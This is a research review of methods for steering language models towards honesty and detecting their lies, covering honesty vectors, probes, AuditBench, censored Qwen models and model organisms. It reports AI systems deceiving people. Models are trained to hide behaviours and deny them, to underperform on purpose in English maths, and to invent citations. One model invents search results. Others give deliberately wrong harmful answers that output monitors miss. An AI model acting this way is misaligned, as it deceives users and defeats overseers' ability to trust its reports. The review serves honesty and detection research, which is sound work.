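Logistic regression also supplies a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, which makes it possible to steer some tokens and leave others alone. Let ρ be a token's projection on the direction and m the position of the boundary. Herbster and colleagues compare three rules:

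- **Uniform steering** adds α times the gap between the average honest and dishonest projections to every token.
- **Steer-to-target-projection (StTP)** changes only tokens with ρ < m, and moves all of them to the same target, μ⁺ + ασ⁺. Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of honest replies.
- **Steer-to-mirror-projection (StMP)** also changes only tokens with ρ < m, but raises each one's projection by 2α(m − ρ). With α = 1, this reflects the token across the boundary.

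Suppose that dishonest replies have an average projection of 3 and honest ones an average of 7, and that the boundary is at 5. The rules then move three tokens as follows:

| Projection before steering | Uniform, α = 1 | StTP, α = 0 | StMP, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Both selective rules leave the honest token at 8 unchanged. They differ most on the token at 4.5, which StMP barely moves.

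The settings that worked best on Llama were far stronger than these. Uniform steering and StMP used α = 4, and StTP used α = 36, which puts its target 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. In the example, StMP with α = 4 would move the first token from 2 to 26. The steered activations may therefore be unlike any that the model produces when it is honest without steering.

### Does steering add honesty or weaken the instruction?

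Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on 112 new scenarios of the same kind. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for how fully it disclosed the failure. Llama averaged 93 with the honest prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. With the dishonest prompt and steering, it averaged:

| Tokens steered | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Reply only | 38 | 42 | 42 |

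The rating scale puts non-committal avoidance at 45 to 59 and partial disclosure at 60 to 75. Evasion alone would average at most 59, so the steered averages of 62 or more show that steering made the model disclose more in this test. The figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer and strength using the same scenarios.

Most of the effect depends on steering the prompt as well as the reply. Steering both raised the score by 38 to 53 points from an unsteered 24, while steering only the reply raised it by 14 to 18. Qwen showed the same pattern. Herbster and colleagues suggest that changing the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. The vector may therefore work largely by making the model less responsive to an instruction to lie. That is a useful defence against a malicious prompt, but it may help less when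 a model lies without being told to.

### The gains on MASK

The researchers then applied the same vector, layer and strengths to MASK without retuning them. All three rules raised the score:

| Model | No steering | Uniform | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 53.6 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 76.0 |

This is good evidence of transfer to new prompts. The gains on Llama were largest for widely known facts and for facts given in the prompt, and smaller in other categories, such as invented statistics. The training scenarios also involve concealing a fact given in the prompt, so some of the largest gains came where the test most resembled the training data.

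It is less clear that the model became more forthcoming. Herbster and colleagues describe their score as the share of honest answers. But Ren and colleagues found that the same Llama model scored 24.7% when only explicitly honest answers counted and 55.1% when evasions counted too. Herbster and colleagues' unsteered model scored 53.6%, close to the second figure, so their score very likely also counts evasions. If so, StTP cut the share of lies from 46.4% to 18.8%, but we don't know how many of those lies became honest statements because they don't report evasions separately.

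### A deception game, hidden behaviours and harmful fine-tuning

In a text version of the game *Among Us*, two impostors must deceive the other players, the crewmates, during group discussions. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, both played by Llama. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP.

An impostor will lose if it confesses, but also if it says nothing useful or plays badly. The researchers attribute the losses to honesty because they say the selective rules cause no measurable loss of ability. Their own capability tests contradict this for StTP, which lowered the same model's score on the academic test MMLU by 16 points. The result for StMP is more convincing because StMP lowered the score by only about 3 points, though a win rate is still an indirect measure of honesty.

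Evasion can't explain the next result. AuditBench is a set of models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it when asked. An investigator, itself an AI agent, tries to identify the behaviour, and one of its tools lets it sample steered replies. The share of hidden behaviours it discovered was:

| Investigator's steering tool | Share discovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 to 0.44 |
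| AuditBench's original honesty vector | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| New vector with StTP or StMP | 0.83 to 0.91 |

A more cautious or evasive model would have made the investigator's job harder. The original honesty vector did not help, so the improvement came from how the researchers built and applied the new one. They credit both the training scenarios and the selective rules, without separating their effects. Because the new vector came from scenarios about admitting to a hidden fault, which is close to what the investigator needs, the result is stronger evidence for using the vector in audits than for a general effect on honesty.

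The last test concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial data, then steered it with the vector from the original model:

| | Original model | After harmful training | With StTP | With StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK score | 56.3 | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
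| Misaligned replies (%) | 0.0 | 40.7 | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Average alignment rating | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

The vector raised the MASK score well above the original model's but only partly undid the other harm. So it doesn't simply restore the model to its earlier state. It affects lying more than misbehaviour in general, as one would hope from an honesty vector.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the harmful training did not rotate the model's honesty direction. That goes beyond the evidence, because two vectors can have similar effects while pointing in quite different directions. The experiment does support the practical claim that a vector from a trusted version of a model can still work after further training.

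### The cost in ability and coherence

Selective honesty steering lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy, although it is supposed to ignore ordinary text and so be safe to leave on. Accuracy was 82.2% without steering, 78.9% with StMP, about 69% with uniform steering and 65.8% with StTP, the rule with the best MASK score on this model.

StTP harms Llama's performance because the model's activations on ordinary questions fall near or below the boundary, so the rule treats many of them as dishonest and pushes them all the way to its distant target. StMP treats the same activations as dishonest but moves those near the boundary only slightly. The detection studies had the same threshold problem, but here a false positive changes the model's answer. On Qwen, where activations on ordinary text fall on the other side of the boundary, StTP lowered the score by only about 0.6 points.

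Steering also lowered performance outside exams. In head-to-head comparisons on general requests, a judge preferred the StTP-steered Llama to the unsteered one only about 9% of the time, and the StMP-steered one about 42% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no loss.

Fluency declined less. On the self-report scenarios, the average coherence rating fell from 94 to between 87 and 89. In longer conversations, the model repeated itself most under uniform steering. With StMP, it repeated itself about as much as the honest, unsteered model did. The extra computation was too small to measure reliably.

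Users have to repeat this tuning for each new model because the best layer varies. It was layer 26 of 80 in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen. After finding the best layer, they also have to check that ordinary text falls on the honest side of the boundary.

### Spreading the push over many layers

Herbster and colleagues steered a single layer. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, instead computed a direction for every layer and spread the push across them. They gave layer ℓ the strength

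α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

which is a bell curve centred on layer μ, with width σ. If μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets a strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 get 0.14.

On MASK, the bell curve beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. Three other models show how unpredictable single-layer steering was:

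| Model | No steering | Single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |

Góral and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength using a quarter of MASK. For the two Qwen models, the setting that looked best on that quarter made the model less honest on the full benchmark, so a vector can reduce honesty even when it is tuned on examples of the same kind.

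How the steering strength was spread across layers also mattered. In two models, the researchers kept the total strength fixed and compared the bell curve with equal strength at every layer, random strengths, and a block of neighbouring layers. The bell curve performed best each time.

These percentages are lower than the 81.2 from StTP, but the two studies seem to use different scores. Ren and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B stated its belief on 18.8% of examples and avoided lying on 76.5%. The unsteered value of 20.8% from Góral and colleagues is close to the first figure, so they were probably counting explicitly honest statements. If so, their gains came from the steered model stating its belief more often, not from evasion.

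But the gains may not have come from a reduction in lies. In the results from Ren and colleagues, this model lied on 23.5% of examples and evaded or had no consistent belief on 57.7%, so steering could have turned evasions into honest statements and left most of the lies in place. One of the two steering studies therefore shows fewer lies but doesn't establish that honest statements increased, while the other probably shows an increase in honest statements but leaves the effect on lies unclear. Reporting how often the model was honest, lied or did neither would have resolved both uncertainties.

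Góral and colleagues did not measure how their method affects the model's ability or coherence. They also tuned the method on MASK, so their experiment is a weaker test of transfer than applying a finished vector to a benchmark not used to develop it.

### From honest personas to moral dilemmas

Clark's AntiPaSTO, which changes the model's weights rather than adding a fixed vector, faced a bigger change of task. After training on 800 pairs of honest and dishonest personas, Clark tested it on 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty. The model answers yes or no to a proposed action, and steering succeeds if it moves the answer towards the more honest choice. Clark added 40 control questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, which honesty should not affect. The results for Gemma-3-1B were:

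| Method | Honesty answers that changed | Changed in the wrong direction | Control answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompting it to be honest or dishonest | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Activation addition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AntiPaSTO transferred, and nearly all the changes to honesty answers were in the intended direction. But it changed a larger share of the answers to unrelated questions. In another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, steering towards honesty raised the log-odds of the expected answer from 0.0 to 0.6 on honesty questions, from 0.1 to 0.7 on arithmetic, and from 1.8 to 3.0 on one type of preference question. This pattern could arise if steering changed how readily the model picks one of the two answers, or agrees, on all kinds of questions.

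The dilemmas also measure which action the model endorses, and a model that advises a user to admit a mistake might still lie about its own mistakes.

Success varied widely between models. With default settings, Clark's combined score was 31.2 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and 5.5 for the 4-billion-parameter one. After a search for better settings, a 12-billion-parameter version reached 43.9, but Llama-3.1-8B never got above 9.4. Results also differed noticeably between random starting points, so a single good run is weak evidence of what another user will get.

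### Openness about reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can make models mention such influences, and whether a vector for one kind of influence also works for another.

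In one experiment, researchers gave multiple-choice questions a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, a hint about how the grader works, or an improper insider tip. They then computed a vector from the difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not. The questions came from MMLU, the graduate-level science set GPQA, and the reasoning set BBH.

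Steering had a reliable effect only on Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the share of reasoning passages that mentioned it rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed, and Qwen-3.5 9B improved only with some of the cues on GPQA.

Mentioning a cue more often is not necessarily more honest. The vector might draw the model's attention to the cue and make it follow the bad advice, or it might make the model mention a cue that had no influence. To check, Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often the model chose the answer that the cue suggested:

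| Gemma-3 12B | Mentions the cue | Chooses the suggested answer | Of those choices, cue not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62% → 89% | 32% → 35% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA | 55% → 62% | 66% → 62% | 39% → 37% |

On MMLU, the model followed the cue about as often as before steering but concealed it far less, which looks like a real gain in openness. On GPQA, concealment barely changed. Most of the extra mentions of the cue came when the model had not chosen the answer it suggested, so they may describe an influence that wasn't there. Steering had modest side effects, making 2 to 3% more of the passages incoherent on average and lowering accuracy by at most 7 points.

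When the researchers swapped vectors between cues and datasets, the result depended on where they applied a vector and hardly at all on its source. Across datasets, the effect of a transferred vector had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its original dataset. Shared test questions inflated the first correlation, which was 0.75 when the researchers used separate halves of the questions. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no effect on their own datasets but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA.

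One might expect vectors that transfer to point the same way, but this was a poor guide:

- In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector worked on MMLU although its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04.
- In Qwen, the vectors from the three datasets had similarities of 0.33 to 0.46, far above the 0.02 or so typical of random directions, yet steering with them did nothing on BBH or MMLU.
- Vectors that the researchers found by gradient descent were almost exactly at right angles to the differences of means, with similarities of at most 0.04 in size. Both kinds had similar effects.

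The BBH example is weaker evidence than it looks, because its vector is from layer 3 and the MMLU vector is from layer 10. The layers in between could turn a change along the BBH direction into a change along the MMLU direction. The gradient-descent vectors allow a fairer comparison because they are all from the same layer, but the researchers compared their directions only on GPQA, where steering's effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

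If nearly perpendicular vectors have the same effect, many other vectors might have it too. The effect on MMLU was also almost the same at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, whereas we would expect a specific effect to grow with strength until it saturates. Nguyen and colleagues compared four ways of building a vector but did not include a random vector of equal length, which would have tested this directly. Without that control, the broad transfer could mean either that the vectors share a useful effect or that Gemma-3 12B is easily made to mention cues on MMLU.

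### The best detector and the best steering vector

Steering for truth had already shown that a direction can be good for detecting truth in a model's activations but bad for steering the model. Bajwa and Poesio tested whether this holds for other behaviours by applying the same procedure to deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The researchers measured steering in two ways. In the first test, they add the deception vector to the tokens of a finished, honest conversation as the model reads it, and ask the model whether the assistant in the conversation was deceptive. The effect is 0 if the answer doesn't change, and 1 if it changes by as much as the normal gap between honest and deceptive conversations. In the second test, the steered model writes a reply, and another model rates it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour being steered and for coherence.

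Logistic regression had the highest AUROC for detecting deception on new datasets, at 0.722. But when used to steer at a strength of 2, its effect on conversations like those in training was only 0.13, compared with 1.53 for the difference of means. The pattern was the same for awareness of high stakes.

The pattern was reversed for sycophancy. The difference of means at the last token was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 on new arithmetic questions, but the best steering vector came from logistic regression with learned token weights, which had an AUROC of 0.77 on those questions. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that averaging over the whole reply diluted the other steering directions, as it had for detection, while the learned weights could concentrate on the word that reveals sycophancy. They never steered with the last-token direction, so the reversal may reflect how they combined tokens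 more than anything about sycophancy.

The layers differed as well:

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Layers with the largest steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6 to 10 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6 to 10 |

Steering against sycophancy at the layer with the best detection score would mean intervening nine layers too late. Detection may work well at a later layer because the model has already made its decision by then, which would also leave less for steering to influence.

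The two measures of steering often gave different results. On new deception scenarios, steering changed the model's verdict on a conversation much more than it changed the deceptiveness of the model's own replies, which moved by at most 1.4 points on the ten-point scale. Marks and Tegmark's large effects on TRUE and FALSE labels also come from a classification test, so they may not carry over to what a model writes either.

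The disagreement was reversed for sycophancy. At a strength of 1, the difference-of-means vector raised the sycophancy rating on new questions from about 1 to 9.4, while the model became less likely to call a conversation sycophantic. Coherence, which the sycophancy rating does not reflect, fell to 4.2 at that strength and to the bottom of the scale at a strength of 2.

Bajwa and Poesio's strongest setting was half that of Herbster and colleagues' uniform steering, and their model was much smaller, so the weak effect on written deception doesn't contradict Herbster and colleagues' results. The task also differed, because Bajwa and Poesio tried to make an honest model deceptive. They point out that stopping a model that is already deceiving needs a separate test.

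## Tests on models that lie without being told to

Almost every lie in the steering experiments came from something in the prompt, so a vector that only weakens the effect of such prompts could do well in those experiments. A model that learned to lie in training may lie without any instruction in the prompt for a vector to weaken or any telltale wording for a probe to detect.

Researchers study such lies in two ways. They can build a model organism, which is a model they deliberately train to have a fault so they can test methods on it, or they can look for falsehoods that ordinary training produced in a released model. Researchers know what a model organism was trained to hide, but its fault may differ from those that arise naturally. Released models are more realistic, but it is harder to establish what information they have learned.

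### Sleeper agents and 32 dishonest models

In January 2024, Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to act maliciously in secret. The models' deception partly survived safety training. That April, the company reported that simple probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to behave dangerously. This was an early success with a fault that came from training. But the probes predicted harmful behaviour, and a model can behave harmfully without saying anything it believes to be false.

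Wang, Treutlein and colleagues compared methods for making models more honest in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. They used 32 model organisms and five test settings. The model had learned to lie in training in three of the settings, and the context put pressure on it to lie in the other two.

Fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception was the most effective single method. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, even though the training data was unrelated to the test settings. Adding certain prompts raised the rate to 65%. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that honesty steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

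Wang and colleagues also found that simpler methods detected lies better than probes for truth. When they asked a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not, its answers had an AUROC of 0.82. Using the fine-tuned model as the classifier raised this to 0.88. So even if a vector transfers to a new kind of lie, asking the model or briefly fine-tuning it may be more useful, because these methods transfer too.

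### Does a model trained to lie believe the opposite?

These figures rest on the assumption that the models were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes something else. Training might instead have changed its belief or taught it to give that answer automatically.

Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The models' developers had mostly checked only that the behaviour appeared, because they wanted to test auditing methods, not lie detectors specifically.

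Many of the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal them, and cheating on evaluations. On three sets of questions, it falsely confessed 17 to 27% of the time. If steering makes this model confess more often, the extra confessions may also be false. The hidden-behaviour test of Herbster and colleagues is better because it required the confession to name the right behaviour.

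Cooney and colleagues then built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, both of which write out their reasoning before answering. There were seven hidden behaviours:

- Four came from AuditBench. These models avoid requests that could increase animal suffering, praise the ideas of apparent Anthropic researchers uncritically, invent citations about AI safety, or promote themselves over rival models.
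- Two models secretly assume that the user is female or male.
- One does badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in any other language.

They left out one of the 14 possible combinations because that model did not lie consistently enough.

To make each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and how to deny it. They had Claude write about 2,000 questions, collected the base model's replies under that prompt, and had GPT-5.5 make small edits to the replies. They kept only replies in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and trained the model on these without the system prompt.

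When asked to translate a sentence into French, one of the resulting models reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. If the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

Since the training data included such reasoning, the model might have learned to write it without holding the belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore used new tasks where the belief matters but the question does not mention it. The gender models acted on the intended gender 60% of the time when built from Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built from Qwen 3.6. An earlier, independently built model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, which included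 a problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

This is better evidence of belief than most earlier studies offered, but it limits which models can be tested. Showing that a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a model can pass the check only if it reveals its lie somewhere, in this case in its reasoning. The test therefore cannot include the most difficult liars, which conceal their beliefs everywhere.

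### Detectors on the verified liars

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on these models:

- **Apollo's kind of probe**, trained on instructed pairs, scores the tokens of the reply.
- **The follow-up probe** asks "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at the model's yes or no. Its training examples include models that lie and then confess, and models that lie and then deny it.
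- **The unrelated-questions detector** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation and uses the probabilities of the two answers.
- **The reasoning judge** is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the written reasoning but not the system prompt.

They trained the first three separately for each model organism, so no direction had to transfer between models. The test questions were about the hidden behaviour, while control questions of the same form were about something the model had no reason to hide. For example, a model with a belief about the user's gender also had to say whether it knew their age or hair colour. The table compares the median results with those for the prompted trivia lies from the same researchers' study of model scale.

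| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's kind of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This figure overstates how well the judge detects lies, because the researchers had selected training replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

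Apollo's kind of probe still carried some signal, since its AUROC of 0.75 matched that of the follow-up probe. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance, probably because the threshold did not suit the test data. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would exceed it, but the test used questions about a model's own hidden behaviour.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the whole drop, the researchers gave the original gender prompts to models without that fine-tuning, so that the same lie came from an instruction. Apollo's kind of probe and the unrelated-questions detector still had a balanced accuracy near chance, so their problem was at least partly the kind of lie, a denial of what the model knows about its user. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so fine-tuning is the likely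 cause of its drop.

That comparison covers only one of the three families of behaviour. The training also started from prompted replies, so the resulting models may be more like models prompted to lie than models that learned deception from rewards. If so, the true gap between prompted and trained lies could be larger than the table shows.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. An auditor might use it as one clue among many, and even a detector of general misbehaviour could help with that. Or a developer might rely on it to claim with high confidence that a model does not hold some goal. Current detectors are far too inaccurate for the second use. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, and Cooney and colleagues report 0.84 for Kimi K2.6, another of the most capable open models.

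To see what 0.91 would mean in practice, suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, and that a detector catches 91% of the lies and wrongly flags 9% of the honest replies. It flags 91 lies and 891 honest replies, so fewer than one in ten of its flags are correct.

### Qwen models trained to censor political topics

Another weakness of model organisms is that a fault implanted by researchers may affect only a small part of the model's behaviour, which alone could make it easy to find. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) implant nothing and instead use Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse to discuss these topics or make false claims about them, but occasionally answer correctly, which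 suggests that they have the information.

To build the test, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics and collected five answers to each from Qwen3-32B. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the final test. They scored a refusal halfway between a false answer and a true one, so the selection favoured questions the model answers falsely over ones it always refuses.

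The researchers also compiled a list of facts for each question from 20 answers by GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor the topics. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and had a third model check them, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols of remembrance for Tiananmen Square, the list includes candles and the image of Tank Man. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and noted which facts the answer stated or contradicted.

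The honesty vector is the difference of means from 306 pairs about ordinary facts, in which the user tells the model to provide either "factual and accurate information" or "false and inaccurate information". The pairs contain nothing about Chinese politics, although the researchers chose the steering layer and strength on the 10 tuning questions. Following Wang and colleagues, they also tried a vector from a single pair in which the assistant either admits or denies that it intends to deceive, and it worked about equally well.

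The second model in the study was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. For each model, the table gives the average honesty score and the share of facts that the model contradicted more often than it stated, over ten answers to each question.

| Method | 32B: honesty score | 32B: facts contradicted | 8B: honesty score | 8B: facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 22.2% | 17.2 | 43.8% |
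| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 52.3 | 19.6% | 19.8 | 42.0% |
| Honesty vector | 59.5 | 9.9% | 25.9 | 37.0% |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 8.3% | 25.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data | 52.0 | 16.6% | 40.2 | 20.2% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 55.2 | 9.0% | 26.1 | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 0.8% | 94.0 | 0.8% |

Steering did better here than in the study by Wang and colleagues. It beat the system prompt on both models. It also beat fine-tuning on the 32B model, but did far worse than fine-tuning on the 8B model. Few-shot prompting, which here meant putting 16 of the model's own correct TruthfulQA answers in the prompt, beat steering on the 32B model and tied with it on the 8B model.

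The Qwen result is some of the best evidence that an honesty vector can transfer from instructed falsehoods to a fault that came from a developer's training. No prompt had told the models to lie about Tiananmen Square, so the vector cannot have worked by cancelling such an instruction. It also had a larger effect than explicitly asking the models to be honest or accurate, which suggests that it does more than reproduce the effect of that request.

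But the results don't show that the vector made the models more honest in general, because methods unrelated to honesty had similar effects. Removing the refusal direction, which researchers compute by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, gave nearly the same results as the honesty vector on both models. Filling the prompt with random chat exchanges also helped, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that several of their methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. The honesty vector may do this too, and steering with a random vector of equal length would help test this.

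*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a similar problem with fine-tuning. The experiment trained models to end their reasoning with either true or false answers to questions such as whether a text's author was male or female, then tested them on the same 90 questions. The training changed the models' answers about Chinese politics, but the change was the same whether the training answers had been true or false. A changed score on these questions therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to be honest.

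The methods cannot have taught the models the missing facts. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, the 8B model stated 73% of the facts over ten answers, compared with 26% before, so it must already have had the information. It is less certain whether the model believed those facts when it denied them. It might have learned both the official account and the accurate one, and have no settled view about which is true.

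Casademunt and colleagues also tried two methods on much larger censored models, which they did not steer because of their size. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with few-shot prompting, and to 82.6 when they dropped the chat format and had the model complete a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects the answer of a "Chinese AI". An honesty vector would have to match these gains, which came from methods that need no access to the model's activations.

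### Reading a censored model or asking it

The same study compared a probe with asking the model directly. Casademunt and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the instructed pairs and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. They tried ten wordings of the instructions and every layer, and chose the best using several datasets, including answers to the 10 tuning questions. Censored answers therefore influenced the probe's design, although it wasn't trained on them.

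The researchers asked the model about its answers in two ways. In the first, they presented the answer as another model's work and asked the model to judge its accuracy. In the second, they asked a follow-up question about whether the model's last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements. The table gives the share of false and true answers that each method flagged.

| Method | 32B: false answers flagged | 32B: true answers flagged | 8B: false answers flagged | 8B: true answers flagged |
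|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Asking about its own last response | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |

On the 32B model, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 71.3%, well below the 86.3% for the model's own judgement. On the 8B model, the two were about the same, at 82.7% for the probe and 83.2% for the model's own judgement. The probe needs much less computation because the model doesn't have to write a new response.

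A threshold set on ordinary chat can transfer poorly to other topics. For each model, the researchers set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat. The probe then wrongly flagged 43.0% of true answers about the censored topics in one model and 3.2% in the other. The test was also easier than real use would be, because it left out answers that were partly true and partly false.

How well a model identifies lies depends heavily on how the question is worded. When asked about its own response, the 8B model admitted fault more often after true answers than after false ones. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that models of all sizes detected lies better when the prompt described the liar as a third party. They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked directly.

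Casademunt and colleagues conclude that lie detection may be a surprisingly easy problem, which is hard to reconcile with the near-chance results of Cooney and colleagues. The kind of lie probably explains much of the difference. A false statement about Tiananmen Square contradicts facts the model has learned, so the model can identify the error when it judges the text, but general knowledge doesn't help it check a denial that it guessed the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues had also trained their models to deny the behaviour when questioned, whereas the Qwen models had apparently not learned to defend their false answers when acting as a judge. EleutherAI similarly notes that a detector could often catch the lies in its own contest by checking facts, without any understanding of the model's goals, and may do less well on lies that can't be checked this way.

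### Steering against prompting, and evidence from production models

The weak results for steering vectors in the study by Wang and colleagues are consistent with *AxBench* (2025), a broader comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues of ways to make a model's text express a given concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning and then methods that intervene on activations. But *AxBench* did not test honesty, and the small gains on the censored Qwen models suggest that a system prompt does little for a model that has learned to disregard it.

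Some of the gap may also come from poor vectors or crude ways of applying them. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that a new vector with selective steering roughly doubled the share of AuditBench's hidden behaviours that an investigator found. It is therefore too early to dismiss steering because one vector failed, but this result does not show that steering beats a good prompt or fine-tuning on the same models.

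Commercial models also give false reports. Casademunt and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes an early version of the model inventing a report of search results that it knew the user could not verify. This case is closer to what developers worry about than a lie about trivia, but a single incident cannot show how often a detector would catch similar lies.

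*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* studies a more regular pattern in released models. Instead of refusing harmful requests, some models give answers that look harmful but are deliberately wrong. This tendency varied unpredictably, even within one family of models, and the researchers found no apparent cause. More capable models were better at producing such answers. None of the output-only monitors the researchers tested could reliably tell that the answers were false.

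Linear probes on the models' activations did detect these answers reliably. The researchers checked the probes on datasets with verifiable outcomes and also used the probes as steering vectors. This case favours reading activations because the text alone gave the monitors too little information. However, all the lies are answers to harmful requests, so these results are weak evidence about whether the same methods would work on a false report of search results.

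## Theoretical limits on what a direction can show

A vector can pass every available test without being the model's representation of honesty. Mathematically, many vectors can have the same effect on a model's output, and the best vector for detecting a property may not be the best one for changing it. Another reason is conceptual, since a model can be dishonest only if it has beliefs to misreport.

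### Different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the later layers use only the first. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one changes the output in the same way, so nobody can tell from the output alone which one the researcher added.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which the model's output scores change as each number in the activation changes. For a small strength α, adding αv to the activation changes the output scores by about αJv. If the later layers ignore a vector u, so that Ju = 0, then

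J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u has the same effect as v. So does v plus any multiple of u, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

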